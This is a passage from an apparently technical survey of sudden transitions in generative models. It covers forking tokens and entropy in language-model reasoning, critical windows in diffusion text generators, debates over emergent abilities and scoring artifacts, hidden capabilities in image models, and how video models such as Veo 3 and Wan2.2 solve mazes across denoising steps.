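*Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026), a later study with the same lead author, shows that sampling noise can produce false forks. The study used two open models with 8 billion weights to generate 200 continuations per alternative for 100 MMLU questions. The outcome probabilities jumped about constantly with few samples, but with hundreds they stayed flat or drifted slowly, apart from a few sharp forks. The noise shrank with the square root of the sample size, as expected for independent draws. With 30 continuations from one token, a true probability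 of 0.5 has a standard error of 0.09, so a change of 0.1 could easily be noise, but the collapse onto Mia Sara could not. The newer results come only from multiple-choice questions with fairly short answers.

### Uncertain words and decisive words

Resampling is expensive, so many researchers use entropy as a cheaper sign of a fork. For next-token probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

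which is 0 if one token is certain and 0.69 for an even choice between two. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured it for over a million tokens of mathematical reasoning by Qwen3-8B. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and only a fifth were above 0.672. Words such as "however", "suppose" and "since" had high entropy, while word endings and pieces of formulas had low entropy.

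Wang and colleagues call the high-entropy tokens forks, and two experiments show that they affect performance. Raising the temperature only at forks gave much better scores than raising it only at the other tokens, and raising it at the others could turn the output into nonsense. In training that rewarded correct answers, a model with 32 billion weights scored 11 points higher on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition when training used only the fifth of tokens with the highest entropy than when it used all of them.

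A token can be uncertain without affecting the answer. For example, a choice between "however" and "but" may have high entropy and change nothing that follows. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that most tokens involved in planning a solution have high entropy, but that fewer than 10 per cent of high-entropy tokens are involved in planning.

Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested the connection between entropy and forks by resampling. They cut solutions to MATH problems at points where entropy had just risen sharply and at points where it had barely risen or had fallen, then generated 16 continuations from each cut. The number of different final answers, divided by 16, averaged 0.63 after sharp rises and 0.47 at the other points. A sharp rise in entropy is therefore a real but modest sign of a fork. Some of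 the difference may reflect position, since an early cut leaves more of the solution to generate than a late one.

*Finding the Cracks* (2026) identified critical tokens in early reasoning steps, replaced them and generated new solutions. This raised accuracy much more than replacing random tokens did, which is good evidence that the critical tokens influenced the answers. But sudden certainty is not always a bad sign, since average entropy falls more sharply in correct solutions than in wrong ones, according to *ERR+* (2026).

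### Text generators that fill in blanks

A diffusion language model works on a whole passage at once. The masked type starts with all tokens hidden and reveals them over many steps, in any order. Other types start from random tokens or from Gaussian noise.

*Blink of an eye* calculates the window for a masked model that can produce only two texts. If the texts differ in 100 places, the choice between them stays open only while all 100 are hidden, so it is settled very early. With ε = 0.1, the window runs from 0.1 to 4.5 per cent of tokens revealed.

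*Parallelism, critical windows, and separations among diffusion language models* (Chen and Wang, September 2026) shows that the width of a window can determine how fast a model generates. The data consist of e^(κd) random strings of d bits, where κ is a constant. Each revealed bit halves the number of strings that still match, so ten bits reduce a thousand candidates to about one. For masked diffusion, the critical window takes up a fraction of the noise range on the order of ln(d)/d. For the other two types of diffusion model, the fraction is about √(ln(d)/d), because random variation in the amount of information in a scrambled string blurs the change. For d = 10,000, ignoring constants, the fractions are 0.09 per cent and 3 per cent.

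A sampler has to find this window before it can produce a valid string. Masked diffusion can therefore need roughly d network calls, while the other types need roughly √d. When d is 10,000, that is 10,000 calls compared with 100. The narrow window causes this gap, rather than masked models' inability to revise a token once they have revealed it, which is a common explanation for such gaps. The gap may be much smaller in practice, because the result for masked diffusion assumes a network whose small errors hide as much useful information as possible, and because random strings lack the redundancy of language.

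Experiments on a trained model also found early commitment. In *Commitment Before Realization*, Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys (2026) guided the masked model LLaDA to meet requirements such as including certain keywords. They switched the guidance off partway and looked for the earliest point at which this did almost no harm. At the median point, 70 per cent of tokens were still hidden for keywords, 78 per cent for length and 55 per cent for sentiment. These medians exclude prompts that never reached such a point. Those were between 4 and 49 per cent of prompts in 12 of the 13 tasks, and all prompts in the other. The experiment shows when further guidance adds little, though an individual text could still meet or miss its requirement after that.

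When a text failed, hiding a few revealed tokens again and resuming generation raised the success rate by about 15 to 18 percentage points. Two methods of choosing a single token to hide usually picked different tokens but worked equally well, so these failures did not depend on one forking token.

The rule for revealing tokens can itself cause errors. In *Fast at the Frontier, Wrong at the Fallback*, Makarov, Xu and Kang (2026) traced every revealed token in four diffusion language models that never revise their choices. Accuracy fell when a model fixed a token before the text to its left, most of all when that token was an end-of-text marker that cut the answer short. Revealing only tokens close to the leftmost gap recovered most of the lost accuracy. *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) describes models that fix a final answer before completing the reasoning above it. Delaying the answer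 improved accuracy in three models, although the test's answer template encouraged early answers.

### Does anything inside the model reorganise?

Ordinary conditioning on evidence can produce a sudden commitment that resembles a phase transition. The cat and dog example uses only Bayes' rule and fixed probabilities, with no neural network. *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* derives a true phase transition, in the limit of very many variables, from two classes of data with known probabilities and no learning.

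Evidence can even arrive almost all at once. *Blink of an eye* connects critical windows to estimation problems in which slightly increasing the number of examples takes you from learning almost nothing to learning everything. One such problem is working out which 10 of 10,000 random quantities were added to make a noisy total. If the quantities and the noise all have variance 1, the formula puts this jump at about 58 examples. The jump becomes perfectly sharp only as the problem grows without limit.

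Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys prove a useful rule about such changes. Let q be the probability, given the text so far, that the finished text will have some feature. The expected value of q after the next step equals its present value, so q can rise or fall but has no average drift. It must end at 0 or 1, and from a starting value q₀, its squared changes add up on average to

q₀(1 − q₀)

From q₀ = 0.5, the expected total of the squared changes is 0.25. A single jump of 0.5 produces this total, as do a hundred changes of 0.05. In the random walk with Δ = 0.4, the first step accounts for 64 per cent of the total on average, and the first three for about 90 per cent. The initial uncertainty determines the total, but the timing of the changes depends on when informative words appear. A name such as "Mia" carries a lot of information about the answer, so a large jump there needs no special explanation.

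The 2024 forking-token paper suggests a similar account, in which new words change which underlying concept best explains the text. It also proposes that language models may settle what to say as they go, whereas people usually plan ahead. A speaker who says "hole" instead of "hotel" will normally correct the slip, but a model might continue with a story about a hole.

Generating many continuations of the same text (resampling) can rule out a hidden plan that already fixes the answer. In a standard text generator, the text so far determines the network's internal activity, and the only randomness comes from drawing tokens. So if the continuations split evenly between two answers, the network has not yet fixed the answer. But resampling measures only outputs, so it cannot detect a reorganisation of the internal activity. Detecting one would require recording that activity before and after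 the word where continuations diverge, and finding a change too large to be explained by the evidence the word adds.

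## Abilities that appear during training and with scale

Training is the slowest of the three time scales, but it can also bring abrupt changes. An ability may be absent from a small network and reliable in a larger one, or it may appear within a short stretch of a single training run. The best-known cases come from language models. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) points out that OpenAI's GPT-3 models get steadily better at predicting text as they get larger, but improve abruptly at three-digit addition. They got about 1 per cent of the sums right with 6 billion weights, 8 per cent with 13 billion and 80 per cent with 175 billion.

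*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of such cases. For example, asking a model to write out its reasoning improved its answers to maths problems only once the model had around 100 billion weights. The size at which an ability appeared differed between families of models. On 14 tasks, Google's PaLM did better than chance with 62 billion weights, while GPT-3 and another Google model, LaMDA, were close to chance with more than twice as many. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data may be one reason.

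Researchers explain such jumps in three main ways. The scoring rule may hide steady progress. The task may need several skills at once, so that smooth gains in each skill produce a sudden jump in performance. Or the network may reorganise internally and start to solve the problem in a new way.

### How a scoring rule can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue for the measuring effect. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and a test gives credit only if all L tokens are right. Then

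accuracy ≈ p^L

The formula treats errors in different tokens as independent, which is only roughly true. For a five-token answer it gives:

| Chance that each token is right | Chance that the whole answer is right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 80% | 33% | 1.0 |
| 95% | 77% | 0.25 |

The same calculation in reverse makes the GPT-3 results look less abrupt. If an answer has four digits, whole-answer accuracies of 1, 8 and 80 per cent correspond to per-digit accuracies of about 32, 53 and 95 per cent. This large improvement is spread over a roughly thirtyfold increase in model size.

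Small tests can also make abilities seem to appear more suddenly than they do. A model that gets each token right a quarter of the time produces about one correct five-token answer in 1,000 attempts, so it will probably score zero on a 100-question test. Schaeffer and colleagues used more questions and found that every GPT-3 model they tested did better than chance at arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the models' scores improved steadily with size.

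Schaeffer and colleagues also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tests. Over 92 per cent of the abilities that researchers had labelled emergent there appeared under one of two scoring methods. One requires an exact match with the right answer, and the other gives credit only if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that combining easy and hard questions in one score can also create an apparent threshold, even if the model improves smoothly on each kind.

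Wei and colleagues had already noticed part of this problem. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that among small models, the larger ones assigned more probability to the right answers, even though accuracy stayed near chance. They thought scoring could not fully explain the jumps, because jumps also occurred in classification tasks, where an answer is not a long string. However, BIG-Bench's multiple-choice score also turns a gradual change in probability into a sudden change in credit. For GPT-3's arithmetic, the effect of scoring is the best-supported explanation.

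### Jumps that survive a smoother score

Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) object in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* that counting wrong digits is a poor way to measure arithmetic. A model that gives 2724 as the sum of 4237 and 5487 gets only one digit wrong, but its answer is 7,000 below the correct sum, 9724. This criticism of the score is fair, but it does not show that the jump in ability is real, because Schaeffer and colleagues need the score only to show that the models' outputs change gradually.

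Some jumps remain even under continuous scores, which can change by any amount, and this is a harder problem for their argument. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports repeated tests of models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights during training. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and a Chinese counterpart, performance rose above near-chance levels only after the training loss (the average error in predicting the next token) fell below a threshold. The same threshold appeared when the researchers used a continuous score, the probability of the correct option.

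A model that crosses the threshold may have gained something narrower than knowledge. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, attribute sudden gains on MMLU to learning the multiple-choice format. The exam can't measure a model's other knowledge until the model can answer in that format. Training loss also doesn't reliably predict when an ability will appear. Berti and colleagues cite work by Elhady and colleagues (2025) in which two models predicted text equally well but differed greatly on other tasks after the type of data changed.

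Berti and colleagues' survey also covers two newer studies with contrasting results. Sun and Wang (2025) analysed 1,186 language models on six benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones, and found no sharp jump with size on any of the 12, although averaging over many families of models could blur jumps that occur at different sizes. Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and found a sharp threshold in the share of the data that the biographies made up. Below it, a model learned almost none of their facts, even after each fact had appeared thousands of times. The threshold also appeared in the loss on new data, so it was not caused by right-or-wrong scoring. They attribute it to how a network divides its limited capacity among different kinds of data.

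*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same point in training. The paper interprets this as an internal reorganisation, but word length and vocabulary are indirect evidence of one because they describe the model's text. A November 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all. Researchers have also observed sharp changes in losses on single examples and in internal representations. They still cannot generally tell which jumps in behaviour reflect a new internal mechanism, which Krakauer and colleagues require for a claim of emergence.

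### Runs that differ only in their random numbers

Most graphs of ability against size rely on a single training run at each size. Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of small transformers that differed only in their random seeds, which set the initial weights and the order of the data. In one task, the networks trained on adding numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the 200 runs split into two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly could not.

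Suppose failed training runs score 0 and successful ones score 90 per cent, and the chance of success at four increasing model sizes is 10, 40, 60 and 90 per cent. The average score rises fairly steadily, from 9 to 36, 54 and 81 per cent, but the most common score jumps from 0 to 90 per cent between the second and third sizes. A researcher who trains one network at each size could find a jump at any point, or see the ability disappear and return.

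In the real experiment, the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually with network size, but the split between successful and unsuccessful runs appeared suddenly. Networks with a single layer could not do the longer sums, however wide they were. Highly successful runs first appeared at three layers, well below the size at which most runs succeeded. Zhao and colleagues argue that this first appearance marks the minimum capacity for the task, which a single run at each size would tend to overestimate.

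To test whether exact-match accuracy had caused the split into two groups, the runs were rescored with a continuous measure, the largest error on any token in the answer. They still formed two groups.

Training large models from scratch hundreds of times would be too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues retrained part of an existing one. They took Qwen2.5, a language model with half a billion weights, gave its last attention layer and output layer new random weights, and continued training it 80 times on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. With 5 per cent MMLU questions, most runs scored close to zero. With 10 per cent, one group stayed near zero while another reached at least 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing. With more than 20 per cent, all 80 runs scored around that level or higher. The runs at the 10 per cent mixture also formed two groups on a continuous score, and a statistical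 test confirmed the split. The group near zero had failed to learn the answer format, so this result does not show that knowledge appears suddenly.

A grammar experiment gives a clearer example of two distinct solutions. Networks had to turn statements into questions, and their training examples fit both the correct English rule and a superficial one based on word order. Most six-layer networks always followed the correct rule, but some always followed the wrong one. Three-layer networks were less consistent, and their scores clustered around 70 per cent correct.

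The groups remain separate under continuous scores, which a measurement effect cannot explain. An internal reorganisation is plausible, since networks trained on the same data ended up using different rules. However, these experiments compare the networks' scores and do not identify the mechanisms behind them. The chance that a run reaches the successful solution changes gradually.

### Skills that multiply

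Image models make it possible to separate the skills that a task needs. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained a small diffusion model on pictures of simple shapes. Each shape was a circle or a triangle, red or blue, and large or small, which gives eight combinations. The training data contained only four of these: the large red circle and the three combinations that differ from it in one property. The researchers then asked the model for combinations that were not in the training data, such as a small blue triangle.

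The model produced roughly correct shapes and sizes by its fourth pass through the data. Most of the training pictures were red, and for a long time the model drew red shapes when asked for blue ones. After about 20 passes, it could draw the new blue combinations that differed from the training data in one property. The small blue triangle, which differed in two properties, appeared suddenly after about 40 passes.

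Okawa and colleagues score an image by multiplying the probabilities that its shape, colour and size are correct, as estimated by three probes (small classifiers trained to recognise these properties). The score stays near zero until the model starts to learn the last of the three. Suppose shape and size are each correct with probability 0.95. If the probability for colour is 0.05, the product is 0.05, although the average of the three is 0.65. If colour improves to 0.5, the product rises to 0.45, and if it reaches 0.95, the product is 0.86.

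They also give a simple model of learning over time. Suppose that a network learns each of n skills independently, with probability p at every step, and never forgets one. The chance that it has all n after t steps is

P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

With p = 0.05, a task that needs five skills starts much later than a task that needs one:

| Training steps | Chance of having one skill | Chance of having all five |
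|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 1% |
| 20 | 64% | 11% |
| 40 | 87% | 50% |
| 80 | 98% | 92% |

The time needed to learn all the skills grows more slowly than the number of skills. The chance of having them all reaches 50 per cent after about 40 steps for five skills, 53 for ten and 66 for twenty. Okawa and colleagues infer that a network that keeps learning basic skills could gain a very large number of combined abilities, because the number of possible combinations grows so quickly.

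The mathematics here is similar to that of Schaeffer and colleagues, but the two groups draw opposite conclusions. Schaeffer and colleagues regard the smooth score as closer to what the model is doing. Okawa and colleagues call the average deceptive, because a red triangle is not a partial success when the prompt asks for a blue one. The product is the right score for judging whether a user will get the requested picture, but the separate skills are more informative about whether the network changed suddenly.

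A product of smooth gains fits this experiment best, but such a product is itself smooth, and the five-skill curve in the table still takes 60 steps to climb from 11 to 92 per cent. Multiplication explains why success comes late and then rises faster than any one skill, but not why the model learned to change colours so late. That delay depended partly on how rare blue was in the data. The order of learning was partly the same for photographs of celebrities, although one untrained combination appeared earlier than the theory predicts.

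### Abilities that ordinary prompts do not bring out

Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, followed a similar model more closely to find out when such a skill forms. They trained it on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, and asked it for small blue circles. They plotted its progress in a concept space, a graph whose axes measure how accurately the model produces each property, here colour and size. Training traces a path towards the top right corner, where the model always makes small blue circles on request.

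How quickly the model learns a property depends on what Park and colleagues call the concept signal,

σᵢ = |∂G(z)/∂zᵢ|

where G is the process that turns a list of properties z into a picture. The signal measures how much the picture changes when property i changes. A stronger contrast between red and blue gives colour a larger signal, and the model learns it sooner. A larger difference between the two sizes does the same for size.

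If colour has the stronger signal, a model asked for a small blue circle first moves towards the large blue circles in its training data. Its path then turns sharply towards small blue ones. Park and colleagues reproduce this path with an equation in which the model's target moves from the wrong combination, z̃, to the right one, ẑ:

target(t) = z̃ + (ẑ − z̃) / (1 + e^(−(t − t̂)))

The equation describes the turn but does not explain it, because it already contains a switch at time t̂.

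Better evidence comes from two other ways of getting a half-trained model to produce small blue circles. One adds or subtracts the component of the model's internal activity that corresponds to a property such as "blue". The other asks for a stronger blue than usual. With ordinary prompts, some of the five training runs produced small blue circles almost every time after about 8,000 steps, and others never learned to. Both alternative methods worked in all five runs from about 6,000 steps, when the path turned, but not before.

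The model could therefore combine the two properties about 2,000 steps before it did so in response to ordinary prompts. The delay seems to arise in the part of the network that processes the prompt. Park and colleagues took this part from the fully trained model and inserted it into earlier versions. Versions from about the time of the turn onward then produced the right images from ordinary prompts, as the fully trained model did.

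A model trained on the celebrity photographs still failed to produce women with hats from ordinary prompts after 2 million steps, but changing its internal activity made it produce them from about 500,000 steps. Vague training prompts can also hide an ability. When half of the training prompts for red triangles left out the word "red", the models in three of five runs still failed to draw blue triangles from ordinary prompts after 2,000 steps, but exaggerated prompts worked in every run after about 1,000.

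Internal reorganisation best explains these results, because interventions that did nothing early in training began to work at the same stage in every run. A scoring rule cannot explain the difference, since the researchers judged the images in the same way throughout. Adding "blue" to the internal activity does supply part of the answer, but the same addition failed in earlier versions of the model, so the network itself must have changed. Park and colleagues also suggest that learning a concept is a phase transition. Two methods began to work at the same time, which supports a sudden change, but the researchers did not test whether the change becomes sharper in larger networks, as one would expect of a phase transition.

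All five of Park and colleagues' runs had the ability, but some would have looked like failures if tested only with ordinary prompts. In the experiments with random seeds, a split between successful and failed runs may therefore sometimes reflect how easily a prompt elicits an ability rather than whether the network has it.

### When separate facts join up

Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, offer an explanation based on the structure of the data. They trained a small transformer on sentences from an invented language with its own grammar and rules about meaning, such as that a man could walk but a telephone could not. The language had 900 entities, such as people and objects, and 18,000 properties, divided equally among ten classes. The model learned to write sentences, unscramble them and build them from given words. Each training step used fresh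 sentences, so the model was unlikely to be trained on the same one repeatedly.

The model learned the grammar within about 100 steps. At around 1,000 steps, its performance at matching subjects, verbs and objects that belong together rose from near zero to nearly perfect, and its scores on the other two tasks improved soon afterwards. Learning which descriptions suit which entities took much longer. Accuracy on this task stayed slightly above 10 per cent, about the level of guessing among ten classes, before climbing to between 30 and 35 per cent. Memorising the pairs seen in training could account for at most 20 per cent, so the model must have been inferring new ones.

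Lubana and colleagues compare this last change to percolation, in which scattered connections join into a network that spans a whole system. Each entity and property can be drawn as a dot, with a line between two dots if a training sentence connects them. If the model has learned that men walk, that men can be stoic and that lawyers walk, the path from "lawyer" through "walk" and "man" to "stoic" supports the new combination of a stoic lawyer. When there are few lines, the dots form small, separate clusters, and most combinations have no path to support them. Once there are enough lines, one large cluster connects much of the class.

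The threshold follows from a short calculation. Let E be the number of entities, K the number of properties and p the chance that any given pair has a line. An entity connects on average to pK properties, and each property connects to pE entities. Two steps along the lines therefore multiply the number of entities within reach by about p²EK. If this is below 1, the chain soon dies out, and if it is above 1, the chain keeps spreading. The threshold is

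p_c ≈ √(1/(EK))

Each class in the experiment had 90 entities and 1,800 properties, which makes 162,000 possible pairs. The threshold is then about 0.25 per cent of these, or roughly 400 pairs. Doubling the number of properties would raise the number of pairs needed by about 41 per cent.

When Lubana and colleagues added more descriptive properties, the model began to generalise later in training. It still learned which subjects, verbs and objects belong together at the same point, since this does not depend on those properties. They report that percolation predicts the delay in generalisation. The formula alone cannot give the training step at which generalisation begins, because that step also depends on how many sentences the model needs to learn a single pair.

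The measuring effect does not fit these results, since the model's loss dropped at the same stages and different scores agreed. A product of gains accounts for part of the later improvement, because ordering scrambled words requires both grammar and knowledge of which words belong together. Internal reorganisation fits the main changes better, because the model's attention patterns also changed quickly to match the structure of sentences when it learned the grammar. The support for percolation is less direct, as it comes from the timing of the model's answers and not from observing paths between facts inside the network. If percolation is correct, an ability can appear suddenly without a sudden change in the data or the rate of learning, because facts that accumulate one by one can cross the threshold.

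## How video models solve tasks they were not trained on

A model can have an ability that nobody notices until someone writes the right prompt. Wiedemer and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for such abilities in Veo 3 by giving it a starting picture and a written instruction, from which it generated an eight-second clip. They generated twelve clips for each of 62 tasks and judged the results by eye. They also measured performance on seven tasks in more detail. The whole study used 18,384 clips.

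Some tasks were standard problems in computer vision, such as tracing the edges in photographs, where Veo 3 scored 0.77 against 0.90 for the best specialised model. When asked to make all the animals in a picture line up, Veo 3 showed the right number within ten attempts in up to 93 per cent of cases, while the older Veo 2 did about as well as chance. In the maze test, the model had to move a red circle along white corridors to a green one. On 5×5 mazes, Veo 3 produced a legal route within ten attempts 78 per cent of the time, against 14 per cent for Veo 2. Veo 3 could also complete visual analogies that involved a change of colour or size, but it did worse than random guessing on reflections and rotations, which points to a consistent error.

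### What else could explain the results

In Google's service, a language model rewrites each prompt before the video generator receives it. Wiedemer and colleagues say that some solutions, such as those to Sudoku puzzles, probably come from this rewriter. To check whether a language model could solve other tasks, they gave pictures of the mazes, the symmetry puzzles and a robot navigation task to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model that accepts images, and it could not solve them reliably. Gemini did better than Veo 3 on small mazes written out as text, but a rewriter would first have to convert the picture into text.

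Wan 2.5, a video generator, allows a direct test because users can switch the rewriter off. *Thinking with Video* (2025) reports that the last frame of its videos showed the right answer to 78 per cent of a set of school maths problems with rewriting on, and to none with it off. OpenAI's Sora 2 has no such switch, but its videos provide related evidence. Among 115 problems that it answered correctly, only 14 per cent of the written solutions in the videos were fully correct, and 43 per cent were unreadable or wrong. The answers probably did not come from the working shown on screen.

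These were text problems, and the rewriter matters less when the difficulty is visual. *VGI-Bench* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used prompts that described the intended solution as explicitly as possible. They helped some models, but the videos often still failed to show the whole solution correctly. *From Evaluation to Enhancement* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports larger benefits from a rewriter trained to work out a task's rules and goal, which improved the results of several video generators without any change to the generators. A commercial service's score therefore reflects both the rewriter and the generator, and how much each contributes varies from task to task.

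Google has not disclosed Veo 3's training data, so nobody outside the company can check how many recordings of people solving mazes it contains. "Not trained for the task" therefore means only that no one set mazes as a training objective. *Thinking with Video* tested whether Sora 2 had memorised answers by changing the numbers in maths problems, and the model did about as well as on the originals. It is therefore unlikely that Sora 2 copied its answers to those problems, but it may still have been trained on similar ones.

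The scoring also matters. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A single-attempt success rate of 14 per cent is enough to reach 78 per cent in ten attempts if all the mazes are equally hard. Since some are harder than others, the true average for one attempt must be higher. The same calculation gives 1.5 per cent for Veo 2, so the improvement is large whether measured over one attempt or ten. But a user who cannot check the routes does not know which of the ten clips to trust. Majority voting avoids this problem by taking the most common answer. In *Thinking with Video*, it raised Sora 2's accuracy on a geometric puzzle about arcs from 68 per cent with one video to 90 per cent with five.

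Wiedemer and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound on the model's ability, because the wording of the prompt greatly affected performance. On the symmetry puzzles, the best prompt scored 40 percentage points higher than the worst for recognisable shapes and 64 points higher for random patterns.

### Reasoning from frame to frame

Wiedemer and colleagues compare the frames of a generated video to chain of thought, in which a language model writes out its reasoning, and call this chain-of-frames. In the maze test, each frame would build on the earlier ones and move the circle a little further.

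Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can World Simulators Reason?*, put this into a formula. Frame i is

fᵢ = g(I, q, f₁, …, fᵢ₋₁)

where I is the visual input, q is the task and g is the model. This is the rule for an autoregressive model, with frames in place of tokens. It does not describe a typical video diffusion model, which updates all the frames together.

In the Veo 3 study, Google's image editor Nano Banana matched or beat Veo 3 on rectangular mazes, although it returns only a single picture. This does not fit the frame-by-frame account well, since ordinary grids do not seem to require a sequence of frames. A sequence may still help with some layouts, because Nano Banana failed completely on irregular mazes.

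Some newer video generators produce a clip in order, one frame or group of frames at a time, so that it starts playing sooner. The chain-of-frames formula fits these models much better than others. According to *Hierarchical Denoising For Multi-Step Visual Reasoning* (2026), their early mistakes are hard to revise because everything later depends on them.

### Reasoning from step to step

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Video Reasoning*, argue that a video model's solution to a task develops over the denoising steps. They call this chain-of-steps. Most of their experiments use VBVR-Wan2.2, a version of the open video model Wan2.2 trained further on videos of solved puzzles.

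To follow a solution as it forms, they decode the model's running estimate of the finished video. Models of this type mix the clean video and the noise in proportions that add up to 1:

x = (1 − s) · clean + s · noise

The network predicts the velocity v, which is the noise minus the clean video. Subtracting s times the velocity from the noisy video leaves the clean one:

x̂₀ = x − s · v

For example, if the clean value is 0.8, the noise value is −0.4 and s = 0.75, then the noisy value is −0.1 and the velocity is −1.2. Subtracting s times the velocity from the noisy value gives −0.1 + 0.75 × 1.2 = 0.8, which is the clean value. In practice the network predicts the velocity, so the result is an estimate.

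In a maze, the early estimates show several faint routes at once, and all but one fade in later steps. A robot appears on both an upper and a lower path. A plant that has to go on a shelf moves towards four different levels at once, and an L-shaped object appears in all its possible rotations, overlaid. Wang and colleagues inspected 200 examples by hand and found several candidate solutions in 72 per cent of them. Most of the others were simpler tasks, in which the estimate showed only one answer from the start.

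### Candidates or an average

Averaging also produces an overlay of options, and the running estimate is an average over the possible clean videos. When two routes are equally likely, the estimate shows both at half strength, whether or not anything in the network compares them.

Wang and colleagues reply that ordinary blur and ghosting have no clear meaning, whereas these candidates are coherent and fit the task. They add that the candidates are much more distinct in the tuned model than in general video generators. Neither point settles the matter, because averaging could produce both effects. An average of two coherent videos is a coherent overlay. Tuning on solved puzzles would make the overlay cleaner, because the network would assign less probability to videos that are not solutions, leaving a few clear alternatives in the average.

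A better test would compare how strongly each candidate appears with how often it becomes the final answer. If the overlay is only an accurate average, a route that appears at 30 per cent strength should be the final one about 30 per cent of the time, whether it is right or wrong. If later steps remove wrong routes, correct routes at that strength should be the final ones more often than that. Wang and colleagues counted the candidates at each step, which cannot distinguish these possibilities.

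### What the noise tests disturb

Their second line of evidence comes from deliberately disrupting the denoising process. They replaced either every frame with fresh noise at a single step, or a single frame with noise at every step. The undisturbed model scored 0.685 out of 1 on a set of visual puzzles. Disrupting one step lowered the score to below 0.3, less than the 0.371 that Wan2.2 scores without the extra training. Disrupting one frame lowered it far less.

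The two conditions are not equally severe, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge in a caption. Noise in all frames erases everything the sampler has produced so far, which should hurt any diffusion model, whatever the task. Noise in one frame leaves the rest of a clip of about 100 frames intact, and the neighbouring frames contain nearly the same information. Even the chain-of-frames formula allows a model to recover from losing one frame, since each frame can draw on all the earlier ones. The test shows that no single frame is indispensable, but it does not show that the solution is independent of the order of frames.

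Wang and colleagues also measured how far a disturbed run diverged from an undisturbed one. The divergence grew gradually and peaked when the noise came around steps 20 to 30 of about 50. They infer that by then the model has nearly reached its conclusion. Part of the pattern may simply reflect that the video is almost entirely noise at the start, so replacing it then amounts to drawing another random seed, and the sampler still has time to produce a good solution.

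Two tests in Wang and colleagues' appendix help to separate the role of the frames from that of the steps. When they shortened the clips from about 100 frames to 17, the score fell only from 0.685 to 0.663. A version that kept only the first and last frames after a few steps still scored 0.581. A long sequence of frames therefore helps but is not essential, and Wang and colleagues compare the frames to a scratchpad.

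With 4 steps instead of 50, the score fell to 0.605. The cause of the drop is unclear, because the four-step version also used a component trained to do the work of many steps in a few and applied the puzzle training at only half strength.

A video model can make some decisions in the first denoising step. Wang and colleagues ran the network on two arrangements of objects, such as a cat and a bicycle, and copied one layer's internal activity from one run to the other during that step. Copying a single middle layer was often enough to switch which object the model treated as its target. The effect was strongest in the middle layers for all ten pairs of objects and all five seeds. This intervention is better causal evidence than the decoded pictures, but the task was finding an object rather than planning a route.

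### How early the route is fixed

In *Video Models Reason Early*, Newman, Zhu and Russakovsky (2026) studied the open models Wan2.2 and HunyuanVideo-1.5 without training them on puzzle videos. They used Frozen Lake, a game in which an elf has to reach a gift without stepping into holes in the ice. For each running estimate, they measured how much movement there was in each grid square and compared the pattern with that of the finished video. In 163 small mazes, the similarity for Wan2.2 averaged 93 per cent by step 5 of 40 and was nearly perfect by step 10.

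The initial noise largely determined the route. When Newman and colleagues added fresh noise to a running estimate and continued from there, the new route differed from the original by at most 25 per cent on their measure, compared with 68 per cent between routes from different seeds. This limits how much a prompt rewriter could explain, since a written description of the route would not change with the seed.

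The early estimates were good enough to predict success. An automatic checker scored each one by whether the elf approached the gift and avoided the holes. Between a successful and an unsuccessful seed, it ranked the successful one higher at least 85 per cent of the time. Running 73 seeds for five steps and finishing only the best took as much computation as generating ten complete videos. With that much computation, the success rate on 8×8 mazes rose from 22 to 34 per cent. The checker used the positions of the holes and the gift, so it helped to solve the maze.

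This commitment comes much earlier than the peak at steps 20 to 30 in the noise tests, partly because the two results measure different things. A route can take shape long before losing it does the most harm. Routes through harder mazes also settle later. Newman and colleagues got their best results on large grids by waiting 10 or 15 steps before comparing seeds. *Learning via Self-Consistency for Diffusion-based Video Reasoning* (2026) studied a different task, outlining an object that a prompt describes, and found that the outlines after 20 steps were nearly identical to those after all 49.

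The length of the route affected success far more than the number of holes did. Wan2.2 reliably solved routes of up to nine moves, but fewer than 10 per cent of those with 13 or more. Newman and colleagues suspect that the clip is too short to show so many moves. They tested this by using the last valid position from one clip as the start of the next. For routes of 10 to 13 moves, ordinary sampling succeeded 7 per cent of the time, the early checker raised this to 16 per cent, and joining clips raised it to 67 per cent. The number of frames thus limits how much of a solution the model can show, even if the model does not work out the solution in frame order.

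When the route was too long, the elf sometimes reached the gift only because the video broke the rules of the maze. The gift jumped to a square beside the elf, or a second elf appeared next to the gift. These endings match the prompt, which calls for an elf to reach a gift, more closely than they follow the maze's rules.

### Do later steps correct mistakes?

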